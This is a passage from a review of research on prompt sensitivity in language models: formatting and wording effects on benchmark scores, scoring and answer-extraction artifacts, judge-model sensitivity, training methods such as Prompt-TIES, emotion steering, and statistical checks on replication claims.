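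The gain in depth depended partly on which model judged the answers. Ji and colleagues had four models rate the same 200 pairs of answers from the largest Qwen model. The persona raised the depth score by 0.35 points with Qwen itself as judge, 0.37 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.28 with GPT-5.4, but only 0.05 with Claude Opus 4.8. The persona also slightly raised the correctness scores from Qwen and Gemini but slightly lowered those from GPT-5.4 and Claude.

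## How much do formatting choices change a model's score?

A persona can carry information about the topic, and a rude prefix can include an order to be brief, so it is hard to attribute a change in score to the role or tone alone. Formatting offers a cleaner test because it doesn't change what the prompt asks. It covers details most readers would hardly notice, such as whether a colon or a dash follows the word "Question", whether "ANSWER" is in capitals, how many spaces or line breaks separate the parts, and whether the options are labeled A to D, 1 to 4 or I to IV. If these details can move a score by several points, a gain of the same size after adding a tip or a polite opening is weak evidence that the addition caused it.

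### How FormatSpread finds the best and worst format

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) made the best-known measurements in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, using a program they named FormatSpread. The program takes an existing prompt format for a task, such as "Passage: … || Answer: …", and breaks it into fields. Each field has a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (the colon and space) and a slot for the text. Another string, here the two vertical bars, joins the fields.

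A set of rules, called a grammar, then defines the permitted replacements. The separator can become a dash, a double colon or a line break. The descriptor can be capitalized differently but not reworded. The program can also relabel numbered options, editing the instructions to match so that a prompt offering options I and II does not ask for A or B. Other rules exclude unnatural combinations, such as line breaks inside the fields but none between them. Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors.

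As in the politeness tests, the spread is the best score minus the worst, here over a set of equivalent formats:

spread = max m(p_i, D) − min m(p_i, D)

where m(p_i, D) is the model's score on test set D with format p_i. Adding more formats can only increase the spread or leave it unchanged, so two spreads are comparable only if they come from similar numbers of formats.

Testing hundreds of formats on every question is expensive. FormatSpread saves money with Thompson sampling, a method that spends most of the tests on the most promising candidates. It represents what it knows about each format's true score as a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible scores with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). Suppose the original format scores 60%. The program starts every format with β = 5 and α = 5 × 0.6/0.4 = 7.5, which gives a mean of 60%. It then tests formats in batches of,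 say, 20 questions, adding the number of right answers to α and the number of wrong ones to β. After one batch each, three formats might look like this:

| Format | Right answers out of 20 | Distribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | Beta(22.5, 10) | 69% |
| B | 9 | Beta(16.5, 16) | 51% |
| C | 13 | Beta(20.5, 12) | 63% |

The program now draws one random score from each distribution and tests the next batch with the format that has the highest draw. If the draws are 66%, 54% and 71%, C gets the batch, even though A has the higher mean. If the model then answers only 10 of 20 questions correctly with C, C's mean falls to 58% and it will have the highest draw less often. Good formats get most of the tests this way, but a format that scores badly at first by chance can still get more tests and raise its mean. Halfway through its budget, the program starts looking for the worst format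 instead, keeping its existing counts but picking the lowest draw.

With 320 formats and a budget of 51,200 answers, an average of 160 per format, this method came within 1 point of the true spread. Dividing the questions equally among the formats came within 4 points.

### What the 2023 tests found

Sclar and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five solved examples in each prompt. They tried ten random formats per task and found a median spread of 7.5 points between the best and worst. The largest spread was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B. Luck is unlikely to explain the median, because ten equally good formats tested on 1,000 questions each would typically have a spread of 5 points or less. In a wider search of 320 formats, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5.

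Formatting could also change which model looked better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one format, a different format had a 14% chance of putting the other model ahead by at least 2 points. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

A format that worked well on one model was only slightly more likely than chance to work well on another, which is the most important result for replication. When one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B 57% of the time and on Falcon-7B 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even between Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the better format was the same only 61% of the time. Many pairs of formats probably differed too little to measure reliably, which would pull these figures towards 50%. Still, finding the best format for one model gives little guidance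 about which to use on the next.

In one of the most dramatic examples, a model had to say whether a stereotype in a passage concerned gender, profession, race or religion. It scored 4.3% when the prompt had a colon after "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without the colons. Such numbers need careful interpretation. Guessing would score about 25%, so simply not knowing the answers doesn't explain a score of 4.3%. A model could score that low by choosing the same rare category almost every time.

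Those two scores came from probability ranking, in which software selects the permitted answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Sclar and colleagues also used exact prefix matching, in which the model writes its answer and software checks whether the output begins with the right one. For what appears to be the same pair of formats, prefix matching gave the opposite result, 61.2% with the colons and 33.2% without.

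### Rewording and model rankings

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested whether rewording the instructions would also change how models rank against each other. GPT-3.5 wrote the paraphrases and human annotators removed the faulty ones, leaving an average of 175 to 240 wordings per task. The main comparison covered 25 tasks and up to 16 open models.

On one task, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 with one wording and ninth with another. In 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of wordings put the models in mostly opposite orders. Some pairs would disagree badly by luck, because a set of 175 wordings contains more than 15,000 pairs and each score came from only 100 questions. A test across all the wordings is better evidence, and it found statistically significant differences in 21 of the 25 tasks.

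Mizrahi and colleagues also found that the effect of a wording change can depend on the model. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

For the 15 tasks from BIG-bench, an answer had to match the expected text exactly, so a correct answer in another form got no credit. Some of the apparent effect of wording may therefore have come from changes in the form of the answers rather than their correctness.

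### Is the model sensitive, or the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) present the strongest challenge to this literature in *Flaw or Artifact?*, where they argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. They gave seven models 12 versions of each prompt, varying the wording, the option labels and the way the prompt requested an answer. They scored the responses with traditional methods, then with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response meant the same thing as the correct answer.

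On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under traditional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when the judge scored the answers.

The order of the models became steadier too. Hua and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(K(K² − 1))

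where K is the number of models and d is the change in a model's rank from one prompt to another. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. With four models, swapping two neighbours gives 0.8. These are the averages over all pairs of prompts for the same four open models:

| Test set | Traditional scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
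| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Rankings on GPQA Diamond remained unstable even with the judge. The four models are all small and may have scored so similarly on these hard questions that small changes were enough to reorder them.

For the multiple-choice tests, the traditional method was a form of probability ranking, so the models never wrote an answer. Switching to the judge therefore both let the models respond freely and made the marking more flexible. The experiment shows that the old procedure exaggerated sensitivity, but not how much each change contributed. The mathematics test, MATH, comes closer to isolating the effect of the marking method. Its traditional rules could recognise equivalent expressions, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either method, so well-written rules can apparently be as steady as a judge.

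In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, from the same month, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 different characters between the solved examples in a prompt. On MMLU, the spread was 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. These results may not contradict those of Hua and colleagues, because the scores also appear to come from the models' probabilities, the method that Hua and colleagues criticise. Gemma-2-9B averaged 61% on ARC-Challenge in this test, compared with 90% under Hua and colleagues' judge. The prompts differed as well, but such a large gap suggests that the scoring greatly understated the model's ability.

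Su and colleagues found an even larger spread of 46 points on GPT-4o, which scored 79% with "@" between the examples and 33% with a question mark. They had to extract this model's answers from written responses. The standard extraction rule failed, so they used one that looks for a few set patterns, such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. The question mark may well have led GPT-4o to reply in a form that the new rule missed, since it is unlikely to have erased most of the model's knowledge.

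Their printed MMLU scores only partly support their claim that the choice of separator can put any model in the lead. When the three smaller models all use the same separator, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 separators and Gemma with the other five. Llama can come first only if the models use different separators.

Faulty answer extraction can make a popular prompting technique look effective. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, but the scoring software can extract an answer from only 90% of its responses, so the measured score is 72%. If adding a phrase such as "This is very important to my career" makes the final answers clearer and raises the extraction rate to 98%, the score rises to 78.4%. The phrase appears to improve accuracy by 6.4 points, although the model answers no more questions correctly. A model that already gives clear final answers would show no gain, so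 the finding would fail to replicate.

### How far does the objection reach?

Hua and colleagues had people grade Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each test set under all 12 prompts. Their verdicts closely matched the judge's, so a lenient judge is unlikely to explain the result. But the same check shows that some sensitivity is real. Gemma-2 was either right under all 12 prompts or wrong under all 12 on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of the harder GPQA Diamond questions. On nearly half of the GPQA Diamond questions, the choice of prompt changed whether the answer was right. Wharton found the same pattern of effects on individual questions when it compared "Please" with "I order you to".

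Hua and colleagues tested newer models trained to follow instructions, while several of Sclar and colleagues' models had no such training. The new results therefore don't prove that the old ones were wrong about LLaMA-2. But Sclar and colleagues did find signs of the same problem. With exact prefix matching, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Low-scoring formats also tended to be ones where the model often gave no valid answer.

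When software has to use a model's answer, a missing or unreadable answer is a failure. A program written to read "B" may crash when it receives "The second option is correct", even if that answer is right. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) therefore measures two ranges, one for accuracy and one for the share of outputs that software can read. It covers 140,000 outputs from four models, across seven tasks and five ways of formatting the same question. It finds that sensitivity differs sharply between models.

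Developers can avoid some of these failures with settings that force a model to produce a valid format, such as JSON, a standard way of laying out data for software. But they still have to describe the format in the prompt. *The Format Tax* (2026) left out the condition that enforced a format without describing it in the prompt, because the output was incoherent.

Model judges are also sensitive to wording. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges 880 items under pairs of equivalent instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" To allow for random variation, they compared how often each judge agreed with itself across the two wordings with how often it did so when the same wording was repeated. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks. The largest drop, about three times the next largest, came when judges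 rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. In a much smaller test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used two equivalent instructions to ask which of two responses was better. Over 20 trials per question, GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict was the same under both instructions on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's was the same on 7.

This is a limited problem for Hua and colleagues, because they gave their judge the correct answers, and switching the judge to GPT-4o-mini on ARC-Challenge barely changed the scores. It matters more for studies in which a model rates depth or clarity without an answer key, as in several of the persona experiments.

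Results from multiple-choice tests may also not generalize to other tasks. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the probability of a response changes when an equivalent prompt replaces the original. On MMLU, changing the template affected Llama-3-8B about ten times as much as paraphrasing did (1.11 against 0.11 on the paper's index). On open-ended requests, paraphrasing had the larger effect (0.25 against 0.15). The index can register a change in probability even when the written answer stays the same, so it does not measure how often a user would notice a difference.

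### Formatting and newer models

Small formatting changes seem to lower the scores of recent commercial models only slightly. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks to both ends of each question. For each model, they took the largest loss on each of six multiple-choice test sets and averaged these losses. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.9 points and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 0.8, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 21.6. Taking the worst of several results exaggerates the losses, so the GPT-5 figure in particular may be noise.

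Typos, split words and similar damage to the words themselves lowered scores more, by up to 6.5 points on average for Claude and 9.3 for GPT-5. Paraphrasing lowered Claude's score by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7, so the two models had different weaknesses. The researchers ran each condition only once, so some of this variation may be random.

Romanou and colleagues also report that a single change to the prompts altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. This figure counts even a swap between two adjacent models, so the changes were often smaller than it suggests. Quotation marks and line breaks at the ends of prompts reordered the models more, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 when the prompts contained no solved examples.

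Many people write long prompts in Markdown, which marks headings and lists with symbols such as "#" and "-". *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) compared it with plain text, prose and tables on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models. In one experiment, the models had to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. The share of rules they followed usually differed by 2 percentage points or less between Markdown and plain text, and neither format was consistently better.

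Gemini was a clear exception with the other formats. With 40 rules, the share it followed was 18 points lower when the rules were in prose than in plain text, while every other model stayed within 1 point. Many of Gemini's failed responses contained no essay, only what looked like the end of its private check of the rules. Averaging the five models' scores would have hidden this failure.

In Eliav's other experiment, the models looked up facts in an invented encyclopedia. Up to about 64,000 tokens, all formats gave scores of 98% to 100%. Larger differences appeared only in very long prompts:

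| Model and nominal length | Markdown | Plain text | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 tokens | 81.7% | 38.3% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 tokens | 95.0% | 85.0% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 tokens | 66.7% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 512,000 tokens | 100.0% | 93.3% | 96.7% | 95.0% |

Each score comes from 20 questions asked three times, so one question is worth 5 points and Gemini's differences are little more than one question. Haiku's drop with plain text is too large to dismiss that way, and length can't explain it because the plain version used the fewest tokens. But plain text was the best format for Sonnet at 512,000 tokens. Three-quarters of Sonnet's wrong answers with Markdown at that length were statements that it had insufficient information, so the format may have affected whether Sonnet answered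 more than whether it could find the fact.

Eliav did not test JSON-formatted prompts, but a 2024 comparison by He and colleagues, which Eliav cites, tested plain text, Markdown and the data formats JSON and YAML on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It also found no format that was best for every model.

### Can training make a model less sensitive?

Explaining the format in the prompt sometimes helps. When Su and colleagues added a line naming the character that separated the examples, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on MMLU rose from 49.7% to 63.9% and its spread fell from 23.5 points to 15.7. The same line raised the averages of two Llama models by about 3 points but barely changed their spreads.

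Su and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on text with randomly varied separators and report that it did not help. The model's spread on MMLU was 2.2 points, compared with 1.2 after ordinary training on the same data. The test could hardly have shown a benefit, because the spread after ordinary training was already so small.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) compared training methods on four open models from two families. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between wording and example, meaning that a wording that helped with one example hurt with another. The share exceeded 70% on some tasks. Searching for the best wording cannot remove this variation, because no wording is best for every example.

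The simplest training method shows the model several wordings of each example. Two others add a penalty, one for differences in output probabilities across wordings and the other for differences in the model's internal representations of them. Sadrieh found that these methods could improve performance but did not reliably make answers to individual examples more stable.

One reason may be that different wordings produce conflicting changes to the model during training. Each wording produces a gradient, a set of proposed changes to the model's parameters, and the standard method averages these gradients. For 57% of the parameters, at least two wordings produced changes in opposite directions, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the total size of the changes. Sadrieh's Prompt-TIES method instead discards the smallest changes, finds the majority direction for each parameter and averages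 only the changes in that direction. If three wordings produce changes of +3, +2 and −1, ordinary averaging gives +1.3, while averaging only the two that agree gives +2.5.

Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE, a variant that discards suggested parameter changes at random, nearly halved the variance on individual examples with little loss of overall accuracy. This result applies to models in which training adjusted all the parameters, not to those in which it adjusted only a small added set. People who only send prompts to a commercial model cannot use either technique, so they depend on the developer to train the model to be less sensitive to formatting.

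## Why does the same wording act differently on different models?

There is good evidence that training can make a technique redundant, and that a model already scoring near 100% has little left to gain. Some companies also alter the models they host without announcing it, although no one has yet confirmed a link between such a change and a failed replication. Familiar phrasing explains some differences between prompts on some tasks. It is plausible that added text distracts a model, and that each developer's training gives a phrase a different effect, but the evidence for both is mostly indirect.

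### Training can make a technique redundant

Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt doesn't help a model that developers have already trained to reason by default. If this explanation is right, the gain should be smaller in newer models, their ordinary answers should already contain reasoning, and forbidding that reasoning should lower their scores. The retests of step-by-step prompting confirmed all three predictions, so this cause is well established for that technique.

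The explanation that models have learned to use a prompted method unasked is much less convincing for prompts that offer tips or make threats, because these describe no method to learn. Developers may have trained models to answer equally well whether or not anyone offers money, but there is little evidence that tips raised accuracy in the first place.

Redundancy also can't explain why a prompt that helps one model would harm another, because a redundant prompt should have no effect. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) reports such a reversal. The prompt told the model to act as "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and to use no common sense or outside knowledge. On 100 GSM8K problems, GPT-4o scored 97% with these rules and 93% with a simple request to think step by step. On 1,317 problems, GPT-5 scored 94.0% with the rules and 96.4% without them.

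In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't show up. With the simple request, GPT-4o allowed for the absent guests twice and calculated too few bags. The rules prevented that mistake, but Khan argues that the same rules made GPT-5 read other problems too literally.

The loss on GPT-5 is 31 problems, which is unlikely to be chance. The gain on GPT-4o is only four problems, and a result of four wins and no losses has a p-value of 0.125. It is also unclear which model Khan tested, because the version name given for GPT-5 is dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released it.

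### How much room is there to improve?

A model that scores 99% can gain at most one point. Below that ceiling, the starting point still matters. Suppose that a phrase adds 0.4 to the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model answers correctly. The gain then depends on p:

| Probability before | Probability after | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.2% | 4.2 points |
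| 50% | 59.9% | 9.9 points |
| 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 points |
| 99% | 99.3% | 0.3 points |

The same phrase could therefore look useful on a middling model and useless on a strong one. However, the overall score does not show how many questions the model answers correctly about half the time. A model that scores 50% might consistently get half the questions right and the other half wrong, in which case a phrase with a slight effect would change almost none of its results.

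Several results fit this account. Tone made almost no difference to GPT-5-nano on questions where it scored above 99%. Sadrieh found that when models only had to choose among fixed answers, the stronger ones soon approached the maximum score, which hid differences between training methods. But chance also affects scores most on items near 50%. With 100 runs per prompt, chance typically produces a difference between prompts of 7 points on an item at 50% and 3 points on one at 95%.

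The ceiling exists because no score can exceed 100%. The claim that a phrase most affects items a model gets right about half the time also assumes that the phrase shifts the log-odds of a correct answer by a similar amount on every item, which may be false. Even a model with room to improve may not do so. GPT-4o had plenty of room on GPQA Diamond, but none of the tips and threats Wharton tested significantly changed its average score there.

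### Are familiar phrases better?

A model may respond best to wording that resembles its training text. Researchers measure how expected a text is with perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p_i)

where n is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. Lower values mean more predictable text. Two models can give the same sentence different perplexities, so this account predicts that the best wording will vary between models.

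Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, using open models that had not been trained to follow instructions. When they asked OPT-175B to sort news articles by topic, "What is this piece of news regarding?" scored 40.9% and "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" scored 71.2%. They produced about 100 or more wordings for each task by paraphrasing prompts and by translating them into other languages and back, then correlated each wording's perplexity with its accuracy. A correlation of −1 would mean that accuracy fell in a straight line as perplexity rose.

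| Task | OPT-175B | OPT-1.3B | Bloom-176B |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.77 | −0.56 | −0.44 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | −0.51 | −0.02 | −0.35 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | +0.14 | +0.24 | −0.08 |
| Offensive tweets | +0.18 | −0.50 | −0.20 |

Perplexity predicted accuracy well on news topics, where it accounted for about 59% of the variation in OPT-175B's accuracy (0.77 squared). On the other tasks, the relationship was weaker or changed direction between models. Choosing low-perplexity prompts raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 points on OPT and 2.3 on Bloom. Predictable prompts may also work better because they are clearer. Gonen and colleagues searched OPT's training data for their 108 news prompts and found only nine word for word, too few to test directly whether frequency matters.

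Familiarity explains even less about personas. Zheng and colleagues compared how often each of their 162 roles appears in books with the accuracy it produced. The strongest correlation on any model was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Lower perplexity went with higher accuracy on Flan-T5 and Mistral but lower accuracy on Llama and Qwen. If familiarity were the main cause, the relationship should have had the same sign on all four models.

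### Does added text distract the model?

When a model processes a token, it combines information from the earlier tokens in proportions called attention weights. The weights add up to 1, so any added sentence takes some weight from the rest of the prompt. The weight on token j is

a_j = e^(s_j) / Σ e^(s_k)

where s_j is a relevance score that the model computes for that token. If these exponentials add up to 100 for the original prompt and 5 for an added sentence, each original token loses about 5% of its weight. A model that gives the added sentence very low scores loses almost nothing, so the same sentence could distract one model and not another.

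On this account, irrelevant text should do harm whatever its tone, and longer text should do more harm. Joshi and colleagues' control with unemotional text supports the first prediction. But Dokme and colleagues found no consistent harm from neutral rewrites about as long as their emotional ones, so the content of the added text seems to matter more than its length. Neither study measured attention weights.

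*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) provides indirect evidence that the text around a question strongly influences a model's output. The study combined 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each test set and measured the score that a model gave to the next token. In nine of 11 small models, the template explained more of the variation than the question did. This influence may not be distraction, because a template also specifies what form the answer should take. Distraction is still a reasonable conjecture about why irrelevant phrases sometimes lower scores slightly.

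### Each developer trains its models differently

In post-training, developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers, suitable styles and requests to refuse. Depending on those examples, a model might treat a threat as an instruction to try harder, a reason to refuse or part of a story. The two Gemini models often answered Wharton's "Email" prompt as a message, but the prompt did not significantly change the scores of GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini.

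Comparing a model before and after post-training is the best test of whether post-training causes the difference. In Yin and colleagues' study, rude prompts hurt Llama 2's performance far more with post-training than without it. This is strong evidence, but only for one prompt and one model. The cause is conjecture for most other phrases, because leading companies generally don't release versions of their commercial models from before post-training.

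Post-training isn't the only source of differences. Sadrieh gave four open models further training on the same collection of tasks, with one template per task, and found that the best template to train on varied from model to model. On Qwen3-8B, the choice between two templates changed the average score by 8.4 points on a measure of overlap with the expected text. The models already differed before this training, and the same examples affected them differently. To isolate the effect of post-training, researchers could train copies of one model on different sets of instructions and then test the same phrases on each copy.

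### Hosted models can change without notice

A phrase can also stop working because the model behind a name has changed. People usually cite *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) for this, but it compared versions that were publicly identified as different, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*.

Chauvin and colleagues looked for unannounced changes to hosted models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models from 10 providers and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the team counted only large, sudden shifts. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, or about 0.86 per hosted model per year.

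Thirty-four of the 37 involved models whose parameters anyone can download, so publishing the parameters does not guarantee that a hosting company will keep running the model the same way. When the team asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers said they could not share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly.

The team found no changes in 19 models hosted by OpenAI, but it observed them for a combined total of only 6.9 years, so a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per model per year is still plausible. It did detect a change in GPT-4o as hosted by Microsoft's Azure. Researchers should therefore record who hosted a model as well as its name, although the Azure change doesn't explain why rude prompts lost their advantage when Dobariya and Kumar retested GPT-4o.

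The method cannot distinguish a new model from new software or hardware, or show whether accuracy changed. Other changes affect only some users. In 2025, someone altered the system prompt of Grok on the social network X three times. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) mentions a case where routing errors affected up to 16% of requests. A researcher testing a phrase during such an incident could get a result that nobody can later reproduce.

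### Why do prompts with the same meaning give different answers?

Liu and Chu approach this question mathematically. Inside a model, a prompt becomes a long list of numbers, which successive layers transform. Call the lists for two equivalent prompts h₀ and h₁, and let g be the gradient, which describes how the log-probability of the correct next token responds to a small change in each number. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a straight line, gives

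ln p₁ − ln p₀ ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of the correct token under the two prompts. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this difference can be no more than

‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

where the double bars denote length. Suppose the gradient has a length of 0.02 and the two lists are 70 apart. The limit is then 1.4, which would allow the probability to rise or fall by a factor of about four. It might also not change at all, because the effect depends on the direction of the difference as well as its size. Both g and h depend on the model's parameters, so a change of wording can help one model, harm another and leave a third unaffected.

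In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the later layers. The gradient shrank, but not enough to keep the limit from rising. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, which brought pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they don't group equivalent prompts this way.

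The inequality is sound, but that conclusion is less certain. Liu and Chu rescaled the image classifier's lists to a length of 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. They did not rescale the language model's lists, since a distance of 70 would then be impossible, and the length of those lists usually grows from layer to layer. Part of the apparent separation may therefore be a difference of scale. Sensitivity fell when they forced the two prompts' lists to match at one layer, but that is expected once the difference is removed. Their largest model also had only 4 billion parameters.

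### Are larger models less sensitive?

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, examined how combinations of words affect an answer. In "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither word means alone. To measure the effect of such a pair, the researchers mask words and compare the results:

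I = v(both) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither)

Here v is the log-odds of the correct answer with only the named words left visible. If v is 1.5 with both words, 0.2 with only "green", 0.1 with only "hand" and 0 with neither, the interaction is 1.2. Larger groups of words have interactions too.

The researchers then changed details of the template, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" fell only from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Even when the model's answer stayed the same, most of the important interactions changed sign or greatly changed in size.

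Qin and colleagues scored the sensitivity of 50 open models on a scale from 0, where no important interaction changed, to 2, where every one vanished or reversed. Scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B. Larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series, and almost all instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than the models they were tuned from. Including a single worked example in the prompt also reduced sensitivity considerably.

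Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, were more sensitive to prompt changes than ordinary models in the same family. This held even when both types used a similar number of parameters per token. The researchers suggest this may be because a small change in the prompt sends the text through different parts of the model.

Scores on this scale tended to be worse in models whose answers changed more often, so the scale captures something users would notice. But the formula can break down any function of masked words into these interactions, so the breakdown doesn't prove that a model reasons by adding them up.

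Older evidence, however, suggests that larger models can be more sensitive to wording. Sadrieh cites a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues in which the standard deviation of scores across equivalent prompts rose from 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat to 0.156 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model's best and worst prompts were 45 points apart. Part of the increase may be due to the larger model's higher average score, since low scores have more room to vary as they rise.

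Sadrieh's own results are mixed. The larger models' answers to individual examples varied less across templates, but the gap between the best and worst templates narrowed with size in the Llama family and widened in the Qwen family. Zheng and colleagues found no general relationship between size and sensitivity to personas, and more of their personas lowered accuracy on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 than on the smaller one. Larger size and instruction tuning often make a model less sensitive to wording, but not always.

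### Emotions and personas inside a model

Models have internal patterns that correspond to emotion, and changing them can change behaviour. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, looked for features inside Qwen3-8B that responded to changes in the emotional label in a prompt. They arranged the features on three scales: negative to positive, calm to excited, and powerless to in control. They then used a method called steering to strengthen or weaken the features without changing the prompt.

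Accuracy generally rose with moderate steering and fell at the extremes. A moderately excited setting improved success by an average of 4.7% over neutral. The model did best on easier problems when steered towards powerlessness, and on harder mathematics and science problems when steered slightly towards control.

If accuracy follows an inverted U, rising and then falling as a model's level of excitement increases, the same phrase can help one model and hurt another. Suppose that accuracy in percent is 70 − 0.5(a − 3)², where a is the level of excitement, and that a phrase raises a by 3. A model that starts at 0 improves from 65.5% to 70%, while a model that starts at 3, the best level, falls from 70% to 65.5%. The phrase raises a equally in both models, but the changes in accuracy average to zero. The same cancellation can happen within one model if the best level varies from question to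 question.

A phrase may also not change a model's internal state enough to have an effect. Most of the sentences Zhao and colleagues placed before questions described the user's feelings, and a model can represent a user as angry without changing the way steering would change it. Words also carry other information, which may have its own effects.

The steering results come from one model, and Sun and colleagues identified the best settings after seeing the scores, which exaggerates the gains. But on a logic test, steering randomly chosen features along the negative-to-positive scale changed accuracy far less than steering the emotional ones, so the effects were not just the result of disturbing the model. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) also changed models' behaviour by steering, at every size it tested from 124 million to 3 billion parameters.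 It found that emotions have a different internal structure in small models than in the largest ones, which is another reason to expect a phrase's effects to vary between models.

*Steering at the Source* (2026) similarly traced personas to specific components within a particular layer, and intervening there made a persona much more pronounced. That does not mean a stronger persona would make answers more accurate, and expert roles did not improve accuracy in Xiao and colleagues' tests.

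## How can a real effect on one model be told from chance and selection?

When a phrase seems to help one model, the gain may come from the choice of questions, from reporting only the best of many phrases, or from making so many comparisons that some look significant by luck. Such a gain needs no explanation in terms of training or attention. A reader can often check for these errors with simple arithmetic.

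### Ten runs of the same 50 questions

In Dobariya and Kumar's 2025 study, GPT-4o scored 4 percentage points higher with very rude prompts than with very polite ones, a gain of two questions out of 50. They compared ten runs in each tone using a t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error. A result above about 2 is usually significant. The very polite runs all scored 80% or 82%, and the very rude runs scored 82% to 86%. Because the runs varied so little, the p-value was tiny (the paper prints it as 0.0).

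That p-value is good evidence that GPT-4o would have shown a similar gap if the researchers had run the same 50 questions again the same day. It is no evidence about other questions, which are what most users care about. For that, the analysis has to treat the question, not the run, as its unit. Let d_i be the share of very rude runs in which the model got question i right, minus the share of very polite runs. Over n questions, the average difference and its standard error are

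d̄ = (1/n) Σ d_i

SE = √( Σ(d_i − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

Suppose two questions went from wrong in every run to right in every run, and the other 48 did not change. The average difference is then 4 points with a standard error of 2.8, so t is about 1.4 and p is about 0.16, which is not significant.

This pattern is an assumption, because the paper gives no results for individual questions. If four questions had flipped to right and two to wrong, t would be only 0.8. If 20 questions had each gained 10 points, t would be 5.7 and the result highly significant. But the published scores fit a few outright flips better than 20 small gains. With 20 questions that sometimes go right and sometimes wrong, the highest and lowest of ten run scores would typically differ by about four questions in at least one of the tones. The published scores differ by only one question in the very polite tone and two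 in the very rude tone.

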